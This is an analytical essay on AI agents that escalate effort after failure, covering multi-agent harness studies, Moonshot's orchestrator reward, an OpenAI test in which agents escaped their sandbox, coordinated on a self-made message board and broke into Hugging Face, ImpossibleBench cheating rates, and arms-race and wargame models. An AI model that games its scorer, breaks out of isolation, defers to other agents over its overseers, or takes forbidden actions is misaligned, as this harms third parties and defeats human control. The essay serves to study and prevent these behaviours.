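With a limit of ten agents per puzzle, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used an average of 1.2 agents on the puzzles it solved and 8.1 on the ones it didn't. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 used 1.7 and 9.3. Rani and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that such systems respond to uncertainty by adding agents, but the harness itself produces a gap because it stops adding agents once one succeeds and continues while they fail. If every agent had a one-in-ten chance of solving any puzzle, solved puzzles would take 4.6 agents on average and unsolved ones would take all ten.

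Opus 4.5 solved ten puzzles with 17 agents in total, so at most seven of those puzzles needed more than one agent. The other 279 agents worked on puzzles that none of them solved. If all the puzzles had been equally hard and every agent equally likely to succeed, a solve rate of 25 per cent would imply about 5.3 agents per solved puzzle, but the actual figure was 1.7. Either the puzzles differed greatly in difficulty or later agents did worse than the first.

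Rani and colleagues also tried smaller limits with larger starting budgets. The table shows the settings for which they give a full breakdown.

| Model | Agent limit | Starting budget per agent | Agents per solved puzzle | Agents per unsolved puzzle | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | $0.15 | 1.2 | 8.1 | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | $1.00 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 60% |
| Opus 4.5 | 10 | $0.15 | 1.7 | 9.3 | 25% |
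| Opus 4.5 | 7 | $0.30 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 25% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 | $1.00 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 37.5% |

Allowing more agents did not clearly raise the solve rate. Opus 4.5 solved more puzzles with four well-funded agents than with ten cheap ones, though it also spent more per puzzle ($5.51 compared with $4.58). The difference is only five puzzles out of 40, which could be due to chance, and GPT-5.2's results differ by one puzzle. The solve rates are also uncertain because they come from the paper's appendix, whose counts differ from those in the main table. The appendix lists 25 solved puzzles for GPT-5.2 and ten for Opus 4.5 under the ten-agent limit, while the main table lists seven correct answers for each model.

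### A main agent that decides for itself

Lyu and colleagues studied what happens when the main agent can choose. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks, ProgramBench and NL2Repo, in which an agent must build a whole program or library. On ProgramBench, the agent can run a finished version of the program and compare its output with that of its own version, while on NL2Repo it has only a written description. The score comes from tests the agent can't see.

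In one setup, an agent worked alone. In the other, the prompt allowed the main agent to delegate to up to 20 subagents at once and let it decide how many to use. With GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the main agent delegated in every run and typically started seven to ten subagents.

The main agent could delegate from the beginning, so it did not have to fail first. On NL2Repo, the runs with subagents passed 47 per cent of the tests after five minutes, compared with 17 per cent for the single agent, so the subagents must have started early. The study therefore measures the benefit of extra agents, but it doesn't show whether models add them in response to failure.

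Subagents improved scores only slightly. On ProgramBench, they raised the final score by 1.2 percentage points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.5 with GPT-6 Sol and 4.7 with GPT-6.1 Sol, at 2.6 to 3.2 times the cost of a single agent. More than half of the 4.7-point gain came from one task. On NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.9 points at 3.8 times the cost. Repeating a ProgramBench task under the same setup changed the score by about seven points on average, so comparing two runs on one task shows very little.

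With GPT-5.6 Sol on ProgramBench, using subagents raised the average cost from $5.69 to $18.32 and the score by 1.2 points, so they were worth using only if each extra point was worth more than about $10. After each setup had spent $3, the single agent passed 68 per cent of the tests and the team passed none, because it had not yet connected its parts into a working program. When GPT-5.6 Sol delegated to the less expensive GPT-5.6 Luna, it scored below the single agent on both benchmarks and still cost more.

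Subagents helped more on hard ProgramBench tasks. On one called atlas, which involves rebuilding a database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47 per cent of the tests alone and 77 per cent with subagents. But a single agent reached 75 per cent when given a short instruction to study the finished program's behaviour before writing any code and to check its own version against that program before stopping. Much of the gain on atlas therefore seems to come from more thorough checking, which doesn't require more agents.

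Across 16 hard tasks, the instruction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 6.7 points and its cost by about 50 per cent, while subagents raised the score by 8.8 points and the cost by 275 per cent. The median gain was 1.3 points with the instruction and 4.9 with subagents, so a few large improvements account for much of the instruction's average effect.

The instruction barely changed the two later models' average scores (+0.8 and −1.5 points). The benefit of subagents also shrank, to 6.0 points with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. The newest model worked longer on its own before stopping. It passed 88 per cent of the atlas tests alone, and subagents added only two points.

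In much longer runs, the value of subagents depended on the task. Lyu and colleagues told both the single agent and the team to continue whenever they stopped, and told the team's main agent to use subagents aggressively. On a task called delta, the team with GPT-5.6 Sol finished 16 points above the single agent and was also ahead at equal cost. On the solar task, it finished 20 points below the single agent. The researchers ran only one to three trials per setup and chose these tasks deliberately, so the results don't show how often either outcome occurs.

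### Training a model to delegate

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model trained to divide a task among subagents. Training updates the parameters of the orchestrator, the main agent that assigns the work, but not those of the subagents. This makes it easier to tell what the orchestrator contributed, because a team can succeed even if one subagent does poor work, or fail even if most of them do good work.

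The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × parallelism + λ₂ × finished subtasks + task result.

The task result measures how well the team solved the original problem. The parallelism term rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, and the finishing term rewards it for the share of subagents that complete their work. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of these two rewards.

The parallelism bonus addresses what the report calls "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything itself. An orchestrator that rarely delegates has little chance to learn when delegation helps, so the bonus makes it try delegating.

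But a bonus for starting subagents also rewards starting useless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving the task adds 1 point to the reward and starting a subagent adds 0.01. A subagent that does nothing still adds 0.01. Even one that lowers the chance of success by half a percentage point is worth starting, because it lowers the expected reward for the task by only 0.005. The bonus is a negative penalty, so it encourages additions that a penalty of zero would only leave unpunished.

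The report calls the result "spurious parallelism", where the orchestrator starts many subagents without dividing the work usefully. The finishing term reduces the reward for doing this. Suppose the term equals 0.3 times the share of subtasks completed. If an orchestrator has completed all ten of its subtasks and adds ten impossible ones, the share falls from 1 to 0.5, so the orchestrator loses 0.15 points and gains only 0.10 from the parallelism bonus.

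In this example, the finishing term does not stop the orchestrator from earning 0.10 points by adding ten trivial subtasks, which finish at once and keep the completion rate at 100 per cent. Moonshot reduced both bonus weights to zero during training, so by the end the reward depended only on the task result and extra subtasks no longer earned points. Zhang (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* that the company has not disclosed the timetable for this reduction. The timing matters because the orchestrator may return to working alone if the bonuses fade too early, or learn to start agents for the bonus if they last too long.

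Moonshot also limited the team's work by counting "critical steps". At each stage, this measure adds the main agent's steps to those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σ (main agent's steps + largest number of steps by any subagent).

Suppose a job takes 60 steps and the main agent uses one step to divide it among three subagents. If each takes 20 steps, the count is 21. If one takes 40 and the others take 10 each, the count is 41. Splitting the work evenly therefore leaves more room under the limit, and adding subagents helps only if they shorten the slowest part.

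Such subagents do not count against the limit either, because critical steps measure time, and a subagent working alongside a slower one adds none. Adding 20 useless subagents that take five steps each leaves the count at 21, though total work rises from 61 steps to 161. Once the bonuses have faded, an orchestrator can still gain by adding a subagent that barely improves the chance of success, just as the imaginary commander could gain by sending another unit without penalty.

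This model can also learn to delegate from its failures. Moonshot built training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits, so working alone often failed and delegating earned more reward. In this case, delegation increases across training updates. Accuracy and the number of parallel subagents rose together during training, which is consistent with useful delegation but does not show that every added subagent helped.

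The trained team scored 78.4 per cent on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information on the web. A single agent scored 60.6 per cent, or 74.9 per cent when the harness cleared its history each time its context filled up. The report emphasises the team's 17.8-point lead over the first score, but its lead over the second was only 3.5 points. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many pieces of information, the team scored 79 per cent and the single agent 72.7 per cent. The team also took at most a third of the single agent's time to reach a given score, and sometimes less than a quarter, though this does not show how much total computation it used.

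Kimi, Moonshot's product brand, announced a maximum of 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls per task. Zhang reports that the next version, K2.6, raised these limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. For comparison, the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 involved about 1,200 agents.

### When activity looks like progress

An agent working in a loop needs some way to tell whether it is getting closer to its goal. The easiest things to count are commands run, files edited, checks passed and subtasks completed, but all of these can increase while the agent gets no closer.

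An agent's own checks can mislead it because it tends to test what it has already thought of. Lyu and colleagues read 17 single-agent runs by GPT-5.6 Sol on hard tasks and found that in every one, the agent stopped right after a check passed. On a task involving skeema, a database tool, the agent's tests passed without ever connecting to a database, but many of the hidden tests failed.

The same weakness can hide damage. On solar, where the job was to rebuild a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run), the team's main agent added a rule that wrongly rejected a piece of text followed by a line break. Every line that imported another file had this form. The agent then ran 27 checks, but all used one-line programs and none revealed the fault.

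Finished subtasks can also make the overall work look more successful than it is. In a separate trial, a main agent divided nine libraries of a programming language among its subagents. Some of the libraries needed to work with a shared part of the program that no agent had provided. Of the 76 tests that only the single agent's version passed, 69 depended on that part. A finishing bonus like Moonshot's would reward completed libraries even if they didn't work together, so the failure still has to be detected from the result of the whole task.

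Long conversations can keep an agent working on the wrong problem. After many hours on delta, GPT-6.1 Sol's notes listed one unfinished item, the colouring of code. When the researchers resumed the session, the model spent an hour checking only that, and six hours later it still passed only the same tests. New sessions that started from the same code with an empty conversation checked a wider range of features and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour.

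That was the clearest of six comparisons. The new sessions made faster progress in the first hour in all six, but in the other five the final scores were close. A new session replaces the old conversation instead of adding an agent beside it. When Lyu and colleagues restarted the same code with a team of subagents, the team improved sooner but scored no higher than the new single-agent sessions at equal cost.

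### Deciding when to stop

The simplest stopping rule lets the agent decide when it has finished. On atlas, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 stopped after an hour with 81.7 per cent of the tests passing. When the harness kept it working for four hours, it reached 91.1 per cent, so it had first stopped too early. But on delta, an eight-hour run by the same model stayed at 74.8 per cent for almost five hours. Forcing an agent to continue can therefore improve the result, but it can also add hours of work without improving it.

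A cap on time or steps limits that waste. In Moonshot's BrowseComp test, the main agent could take at most 15 steps and each subagent at most 100. Such a cap doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, but it stops runs that are still improving as well as those that are stuck.

A rule that stops a run when progress slows should distinguish between these runs. After the first eight hours of a long run, Lyu and colleagues ended it once its score had risen by less than 0.5 per cent of the tests in the previous two hours. This stopped a single agent on solar after 8.4 of a possible 20 hours. The researchers used the rule to save money and did not compare it with other rules. It also relied on the hidden tests, which a harness in ordinary use would not have. A harness that relied on the agent's own checks could stop too early, because the agent might pass a narrow set of tests before finishing the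 task.

A lack of progress may also mean that a session is stuck even though better results are still possible, as the new sessions on delta showed. Lyu and colleagues suggest clearing an agent's context when its score stops rising, but they tested clearing it only on a fixed schedule.

Rani and colleagues' harness could stop work on a puzzle after a set number of agents had found nothing important. The rule saved little under the ten-agent limit, where Opus 4.5 still used an average of 9.3 agents per unsolved puzzle. Stopping sooner would save more money but might abandon a puzzle that a later agent could solve. At most seven of Opus 4.5's successes needed a second agent, so the possible loss is small compared with the 279 agents used on its failures.

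Training could in principle teach an agent to make this choice. Zhang's survey covers 84 works released by May 2026, including methods for learning when to start a subagent and which one to give a job. Zhang found no method that explicitly trains a team of language-model agents to decide when to stop.

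## Tasks that could not be solved: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to do this. OpenAI had given them security tasks, some of which probably had no solution, and many of the agents kept looking for other ways to pass.

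Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. One was OpenAI's technical report on its own investigation. The other was METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and transcripts, which record what each agent wrote and did.

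The tasks came from *ExploitGym* (2026), a set of 898 tasks built from real security flaws in a browser, the Linux operating system and other programs. In each task, an agent has to use a particular flaw to obtain a secret piece of data called a flag. OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks on 7 July. It switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability.

The agents were supposed to work separately, but on 8 July some of them improvised a shared message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files to it, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR estimates that 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

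### The unsolved tasks

Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The agents discussed at most about 15 of the 700 solved tasks.

A task that no model has solved may still have a solution. But according to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited with the intended flaw. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, more than the number that OpenAI's models never solved. Either the estimate is too high or models obtained some of the flags in unintended ways.

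The 93 per cent figure also reflects how long the agents worked. As in the CTFExplorer tests, agents worked longer when they failed, so those with unsolved tasks had more time to find the board.

### From failure to recruitment

The two reports suggest a chain of events in which agents failed, worked longer, turned to riskier methods and then drew in other agents. The evidence is stronger for some of these links than for others.

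OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and that those with larger reasoning-token allowances were more likely to use the message board. But OpenAI set these allowances in advance, so the agents used the tokens they were given and did not get more by failing. The comparison shows that longer runs carried more risk, which could be because failures accumulated or because the agents had more time to explore.

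The move to riskier methods is clearest in individual transcripts. The agent that started the main message board spent hours probing OpenAI's systems, then concluded that its assigned flaw could not reveal the flag and posted a request for ideas. More generally, OpenAI reports that agents often turned to forbidden methods as they continued to work.

Repeated failure can make a risk worth taking because a score cannot fall below zero. Suppose a risky method succeeds 5 per cent of the time and otherwise ruins the attempt. Trying it would lower the expected score of an agent with a 30 per cent chance of solving its task honestly, but raise that of an agent with no chance. Some agents reasoned this way. One that expected to fail considered an experiment that would end its run but might help the others, and wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

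Recruitment is well documented. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had sent over 1,000 messages. One agent with a large remaining budget then handed out hundreds of jobs, and other agents passed parts of them on. In METR's random sample of 30 transcripts, nine of the agents had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Agents also pressured each other, for example by urging a hesitant agent to run a risky experiment as it had promised.

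The board drew in agents that OpenAI had already launched, whereas a main agent delegates to new subagents. More agents could therefore work on the same forbidden project without the total number of agents rising.

Participation in the attack rose most sharply after a success. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers, and another confirmed that it worked. The share of agents on the board who took part then rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. Failure at their own tasks seems to have brought agents to the board, but another agent's success led most of them to attack Hugging Face.

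### Whether the effort improved any score

Before the attack began, the agents may already have had what they needed to pass. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out how to produce the correct flags without exploiting the assigned flaws. But the ExploitGym paper had led them to expect that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained a flag as well as whether it was correct. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag.

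The agents instead spent days looking for a way to satisfy or deceive a check that did not exist. They could not discover the mistake by testing an answer, because an agent received its score only after it had submitted its answer and its run had ended. Unlike a martingale bettor, they could not see that they had won, so they kept treating a solved problem as a loss.

METR found no sign that the agents had discovered a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July. The attack on Hugging Face did not produce the information about the scorer that most of them wanted. But METR did not closely examine the agents' final submissions, so it is unknown whether any agent raised its score by cheating. If any did so by submitting a correct flag, it was because of work done before the attack.

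The incident ended because of events outside the agents' control. Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR does not know why but suspects that an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and stopped the evaluation.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. On 27 June, a security alert led its staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an earlier message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. Heavy agent activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its security evaluations three days later.

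### What training had rewarded

OpenAI traces part of the agents' behaviour to earlier training. Some training tasks were accidentally impossible because a file was missing or a tool did not work. In May, one agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note asking other agents to upload it. Agents that found such notes began to leave their own.

Agents sometimes earned reward by using forbidden methods. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a positive reward. Another had to make a social media post show a particular time, but its tools did not let it set the time. It took control of the machine and changed the time directly, which also counted as a success.

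OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents probed systems outside their task more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents should not have had, rose sharply. OpenAI also suggests that teaching models to collaborate through an official tool led them to look for collaborators when they did not have the tool.

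These findings fit the idea of escalation across training updates. If an agent fails by permitted means and then earns reward by forbidden ones, the update makes both the persistence and the forbidden method more likely. OpenAI documents the rewards and the rising rates, but it infers how much the rewards caused the rise. To measure this, researchers would have to train a similar model without those rewards and compare the two. METR's investigation did not cover the training.

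### Other explanations

Persistence after failure explains why agents looked for another route, but not why so many chose the same one. METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. In 97 cases, the agent's reasoning included a wish to learn about the scorer or gain access to it. Agents could have several motives. Of the 100, 89 hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 wanted wider access to shared systems or passwords, and 44 were exploring in case they found something useful.

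METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer, while OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. Both motives would lead to specification gaming, but the difference matters for prevention, because removing published solutions from the internet would do little to deter an agent trying to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents may also have followed a learned habit of taking and giving orders. Of the 100 agents, 25 cited a direct assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents. These counts may understate the group's influence, because an agent can copy others without giving that as its reason. One agent combined several explanations. It noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

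These explanations are compatible. Failure could have sent agents to the board, training could have made them likely to collaborate there, and the group's interest in the scorer could have given them a shared target. The research model's training in persistence could help explain why it predominated among the attackers, but its share also depends on how many agents of each model OpenAI launched.

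METR could not separate these causes with the evidence it had. Almost all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts came from agents that had some contact with the board or the attack, so it could not compare them with agents that faced impossible tasks and stayed within the rules. It also could not run new experiments on the research model, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use.

The investigators depended on OpenAI for their data, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, apart from removals marked in the text. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although it sometimes made mistakes and had taken part in the incident. They did not have time to check the classification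 of motives in detail. Agents had also altered small parts of at least 7 per cent of the transcripts.

### Experiments with impossible tasks

Controlled experiments can test whether failure itself leads to cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made programming tasks impossible by changing the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, if the correct answer to a calculation was 2, the altered test might accept only 3. They told the models to follow the instructions and not to change the tests, so a model could pass only by cheating.

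One group of 349 tasks came from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix faults in real software. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of these tasks when the researchers changed a single expected answer in each, and on 54 per cent when they added a test that directly contradicted an existing one. It cheated on only 2.9 per cent of shorter, self-contained problems with one changed answer.

Repeated failure increased cheating modestly. When models could submit several times and received a report on the failed tests after each submission, their average cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks was 38 per cent, compared with 33 per cent when they could submit only once. Models with a single submission may still have failed before they cheated, because they could run the tests themselves before submitting.

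In ImpossibleBench, models cheated more often on the impossible versions of tasks that had originally been easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model needs time to understand a difficult task even just to cheat on it. The result is compatible with OpenAI's finding that harder tasks led more agents to the message board, because every task in ImpossibleBench was impossible, whereas difficulty in ExploitGym largely determined whether an agent failed at all.

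The wording of the instructions mattered much more on the shorter problems. GPT-5 cheated on 92 per cent of the contradictory problems when it was simply asked to follow the specification and pass all the tests without changing them. The rate fell to 1 per cent when the instructions told it to stop and explain any faulty test. Under the same strict instructions, OpenAI's o3 cheated on 33 per cent.

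There is some evidence that models' internal activity changes over repeated failures. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) examines patterns inside its model Claude that correspond to concepts such as desperation. According to The Decoder, the researchers asked Claude to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an unrealistic time limit. The pattern labelled "Desperate" grew steadily stronger after failed attempts. Claude then used a mathematical property shared by the test lists to pass without solving the general problem.

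The researchers also changed the strength of these patterns. Strengthening "Desperate" increased cheating on impossible programming tasks, and strengthening "calm" reduced it. This is evidence that the patterns affect cheating. The evidence that failure strengthens the "Desperate" pattern comes from watching the model work, and the account describes this in a single example. Neither result shows that the model feels desperate.

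### Permission to give up

The instructions to stop gave a model no way to leave an ImpossibleBench task, because the standard program required a fixed number of turns and reported each failed submission back to the model. Zhong and colleagues therefore tested a version in which a model could end its run immediately by submitting a phrase asking for human intervention.

On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, the exit reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell only slightly. The exit had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. All the models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and none was the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

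Agents may also learn during training not to use an exit if using it earns nothing. Suppose that solving a task earns 1 point, correctly reporting that it is impossible earns 0.2, and a false report earns nothing. An agent judges that its task is 90 per cent likely to be impossible, and that it would solve the task half the time if it were possible. Continuing honestly is worth 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 points on average, while reporting is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If reporting earned nothing, continuing would be worth more, and any chance of cheating successfully would increase the difference. But if reporting earns too much, agents will abandon hard tasks that they could have solved.

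The agents in the July incident rarely considered handing the problem to a person. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that thought about alerting someone to the cheating or the attack, but none did so. One wrote that it had no way to report its findings to anyone outside the system. Others took their concerns to the message board and treated the other agents as the authority. In one case this restrained an agent, which asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset and was refused permission by another agent.

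Clearer limits may also help. After the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym evaluations with the harness and instructions from its public coding product, which tell the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary tests, the tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. OpenAI changed both the harness and the instructions, so it is unclear which made the difference.

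## Opponents who answer each other: arms races, contests and simulated crises

An impossible task stays the same however long an agent works on it, but an opponent can respond. A rule for adding resources after a loss that stops safely against a fixed opponent may therefore never stop against an opponent that follows the same rule.

Suppose two sides fight repeated rounds and the larger force wins each one. After each round, the loser doubles its force and the winner changes nothing. Against an opponent that always has 100 units, a side that starts with 10 loses four times, reaches 160 and then wins every round.

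If the opponent follows the same rule, the winner of each round loses the next. A side with 10 units loses to one with 15 and doubles to 20. The other side then loses and doubles to 30. After twenty rounds, each side has won ten times and doubled ten times, so the forces have grown to 10,240 and 15,360 units, 1,024 times their starting sizes.

Because one side loses each round, the two sides' loss rates average one half, however large their forces become. Only halving the winner's forces each round would therefore cancel the loser's doubling. Forces of 10 and 15 units, for example, would become 20 and 7.5, then return to 10 and 15 in the next round. If winners cut their forces by only a quarter, both sides would still grow about 58-fold in twenty rounds.

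*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that can do well in some settings harms its own results because of what other agents do. Manheim notes that learning systems often treat opponents as random noise or assume they have none. Testing against a fixed opponent is a similar mistake, and the doubling rule would pass such a test.

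### When both commanders choose

The imaginary commander did best by sending 90 units against a fixed force of 10, at a price of 0.001 of a victory per unit. Now suppose that the opponent chooses too. If the commanders send x and y units, the first wins with probability x/(x + y) and has an expected reward of

x/(x + y) − cx.

As before, the first commander stops adding units when the gain from one more, now about y/(x + y)², falls to c. The second commander faces the same price and stops when x/(x + y)² equals c. Both conditions can hold only if x = y. Replacing y with x gives x/(2x)² = c, or

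x = 1/(4c).

At a price of 0.001, each commander sends 250 units. This is an equilibrium because neither can gain by changing its number alone. Economists call the game a Tullock contest.

The commanders would reach this point even if they took turns responding to each other. The first sends 90 against 10, the second answers with 210, the first with 248 and the second with 250, and then neither has a reason to add more. The price still limits escalation, but at a much higher level than against a fixed opponent.

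When both commanders send 250 units, each wins half its battles and incurs a penalty for its units equal to a quarter of the value of a win, for an average reward of 0.25. If both sent only 10, they would still win half the time and the average reward would be 0.49. But a commander facing 10 units can earn 0.81 by sending 90, which leaves the other with 0.09, so an agreement to stay at 10 would need some means of enforcement.

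When units become cheaper for both sides, the forces grow but the odds stay the same. If the price falls to 0.0001 per unit, each side sends 2,500 units, still wins half the time and still spends the equivalent of a quarter of a victory, so the larger forces use up the whole saving. A side benefits from a lower price only if its opponent doesn't get it too. If one side pays 0.0005 per unit and the other 0.001, they send about 444 and 222 units, and the first side wins two battles in three. Each side therefore has a reason to seek cheaper units, although neither gains once both have them.

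### Richardson's arms-race equations

The commanders compare costs and benefits. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson instead described an arms race as two countries reacting to each other's weapons:

dx/dt = k₁y − a₁x + h₁

dy/dt = k₂x − a₂y + h₂

Here x and y are the countries' levels of armament, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The reaction rates, k₁ and k₂, measure how strongly each country arms in response to the other. The restraint rates, a₁ and a₂, measure how strongly the burden of each country's own weapons slows its arming. The constants h₁ and h₂ represent grievances, which lead a country to arm even if the other has no weapons.

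If y stays fixed, x settles at (k₁y + h₁)/a₁, where the pressures on it cancel. One extra unit of y therefore raises x by k₁/a₁ in the end. Each extra unit of x in turn raises y by k₂/a₂, so a full circuit turns one extra unit of y into k₁k₂/(a₁a₂) units. The effect shrinks from one circuit to the next, and the race settles, if

k₁k₂ < a₁a₂.

If the product of the reaction rates is larger than the product of the restraint rates, each round of reactions adds more than the last. If grievances are also positive, both levels grow without limit.

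Suppose both restraint rates are 1 per year and both grievances are 10. If both reaction rates are 0.5, their product is 0.25, which is below 1, and the countries settle at 20 units each. If both are 1.2, their product is 1.44, and two countries that start with no weapons have about 320 units each after ten years and 2,680 after twenty. Yet at these same rates, either country would stop at 46 units if the other stayed at 30.

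Because the condition depends on the product of the two reaction rates, a country that reacts weakly can keep an arms race from spiralling even when its rival reacts strongly. If the first country adds 2 units for every extra unit the second holds, and the second adds only 0.3 for every extra unit the first holds, the product is 0.6 and the levels settle at 75 and 32.5.

An arms race that would otherwise settle into a balance can cycle if the countries react slowly. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a delay between a change in one country's weapons and the other's response. In the paper's extended model, these cycles can begin once the delay passes a critical value. The paper calls this a "chronic arms race", in which countries build up, tire of the effort, relax and then grow afraid again.

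It is uncertain how well the equations fit real arms races. Richardson applied them to the military budgets of the two European alliances before the First World War, and the combined budgets grew in close agreement with the unstable pattern. But he had only a few annual figures, and two budgets can rise together for other reasons, such as growing economies. Studies of later rivalries have had mixed results.

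In this kind of race, each country responds to the size of the other's forces, whether or not they ever fight. The race can therefore begin without either country losing anything.

### The dollar auction

In 1971, the economist Martin Shubik described a game in which two people bid for a dollar, and each raises their bid in response to falling behind. *Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games* (2011) explains that when one gives up, the other receives the dollar, but both pay what they bid. The seller hopes to collect far more than a dollar. According to *Bubbles are rational* (2013), Shubik advised waiting until "the spirits are high" before starting.

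Suppose each new bid is 10 cents above the last. Alice has bid 90 cents and Bob has bid a dollar. If Alice stops, she loses 90 cents. If she bids $1.10 and Bob stops, she pays $1.10 for a dollar and loses only 10 cents. Bob then faces the same choice. He can stop and lose a dollar, or bid $1.20 and lose 20 cents if Alice stops.

At each turn, the bidder who is behind risks another 20 cents for a chance to win the dollar, so raising is worthwhile if the other bidder is more than 20 per cent likely to stop. The amount already bid doesn't affect this calculation, because the bidder has to pay it either way. The auction therefore differs from escalation of commitment, in which money already spent influences the decision.

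Writers disagree about whether it is rational to keep bidding. According to *Bubbles are rational*, Shubik and his followers held that a rational player would never escalate. *On the Rationality of Escalation* (2009) objects that it is not an equilibrium for both bidders to stop at every turn, because if Bob is certain to stop, Alice can win the dollar with one more bid. It is an equilibrium for one bidder always to continue and the other always to stop, but the rules don't determine which bidder does which. If each expects the other to stop, both keep bidding.

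Chance can also decide how far the bidding goes. If each bidder stops one time in five, the other does equally well on average by raising or stopping, so this is also an equilibrium. From any point, the auction then lasts four more bids on average, but about one auction in 87 lasts at least twenty more.

A penalty on each increase does not reliably stop this process, although it stopped the commanders at 250 units. The commanders weighed the penalty for their whole force against the value of winning, so their combined penalties came to half the value of a victory. The bidders weigh only the next 20 cents, which looks small beside a dollar at every step, and together they can spend much more than a dollar. A cap works better. *Bubbles are rational* quotes Shubik as noting that "no particular phenomenon occurs" once bids have an upper limit. Bidders can then reason backwards from the last possible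 bid.

### Agents that compete for food

Learning agents can also become more aggressive when they compete with another agent. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes two agents that learned to play a game called Gathering. They earned reward by collecting apples, and each could fire a beam that removed the other from the game for a while. Each agent learned separately, with its own neural network. The agents attacked more when apples were scarce.

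Attacking earned no reward in itself and took time that an agent could have spent collecting apples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack takes 5 steps and removes the rival for 25. If apples are so plentiful that each agent collects one at every step, the attacker gives up 5 apples and gains nothing. If only one apple appears every 5 steps and the agents share them equally, the attacker gives up half an apple and gains two and a half, because it collects all 5 apples that appear while the rival is away instead of half of them.

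Scarcity gives an agent a reason to attack even if it is ahead. Leibo and colleagues compared the behaviour agents learned in environments with more or less food, not how an agent responds after losing a round. The agents became more aggressive through training updates, and they were small and specialised by present standards.

### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models as national leaders in a wargame and scored how far their actions escalated the conflict. All five escalated to some degree, and some of them used nuclear weapons, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief on the study, *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024). The most escalatory model was the only one whose developer had not trained it with human ratings of its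 answers, but one such model isn't enough to establish that the missing training was the cause. The general rise in hostility also doesn't show that the models escalated because they were losing.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives more evidence about losing. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. Nine games had no deadline in their scenario but were capped at 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

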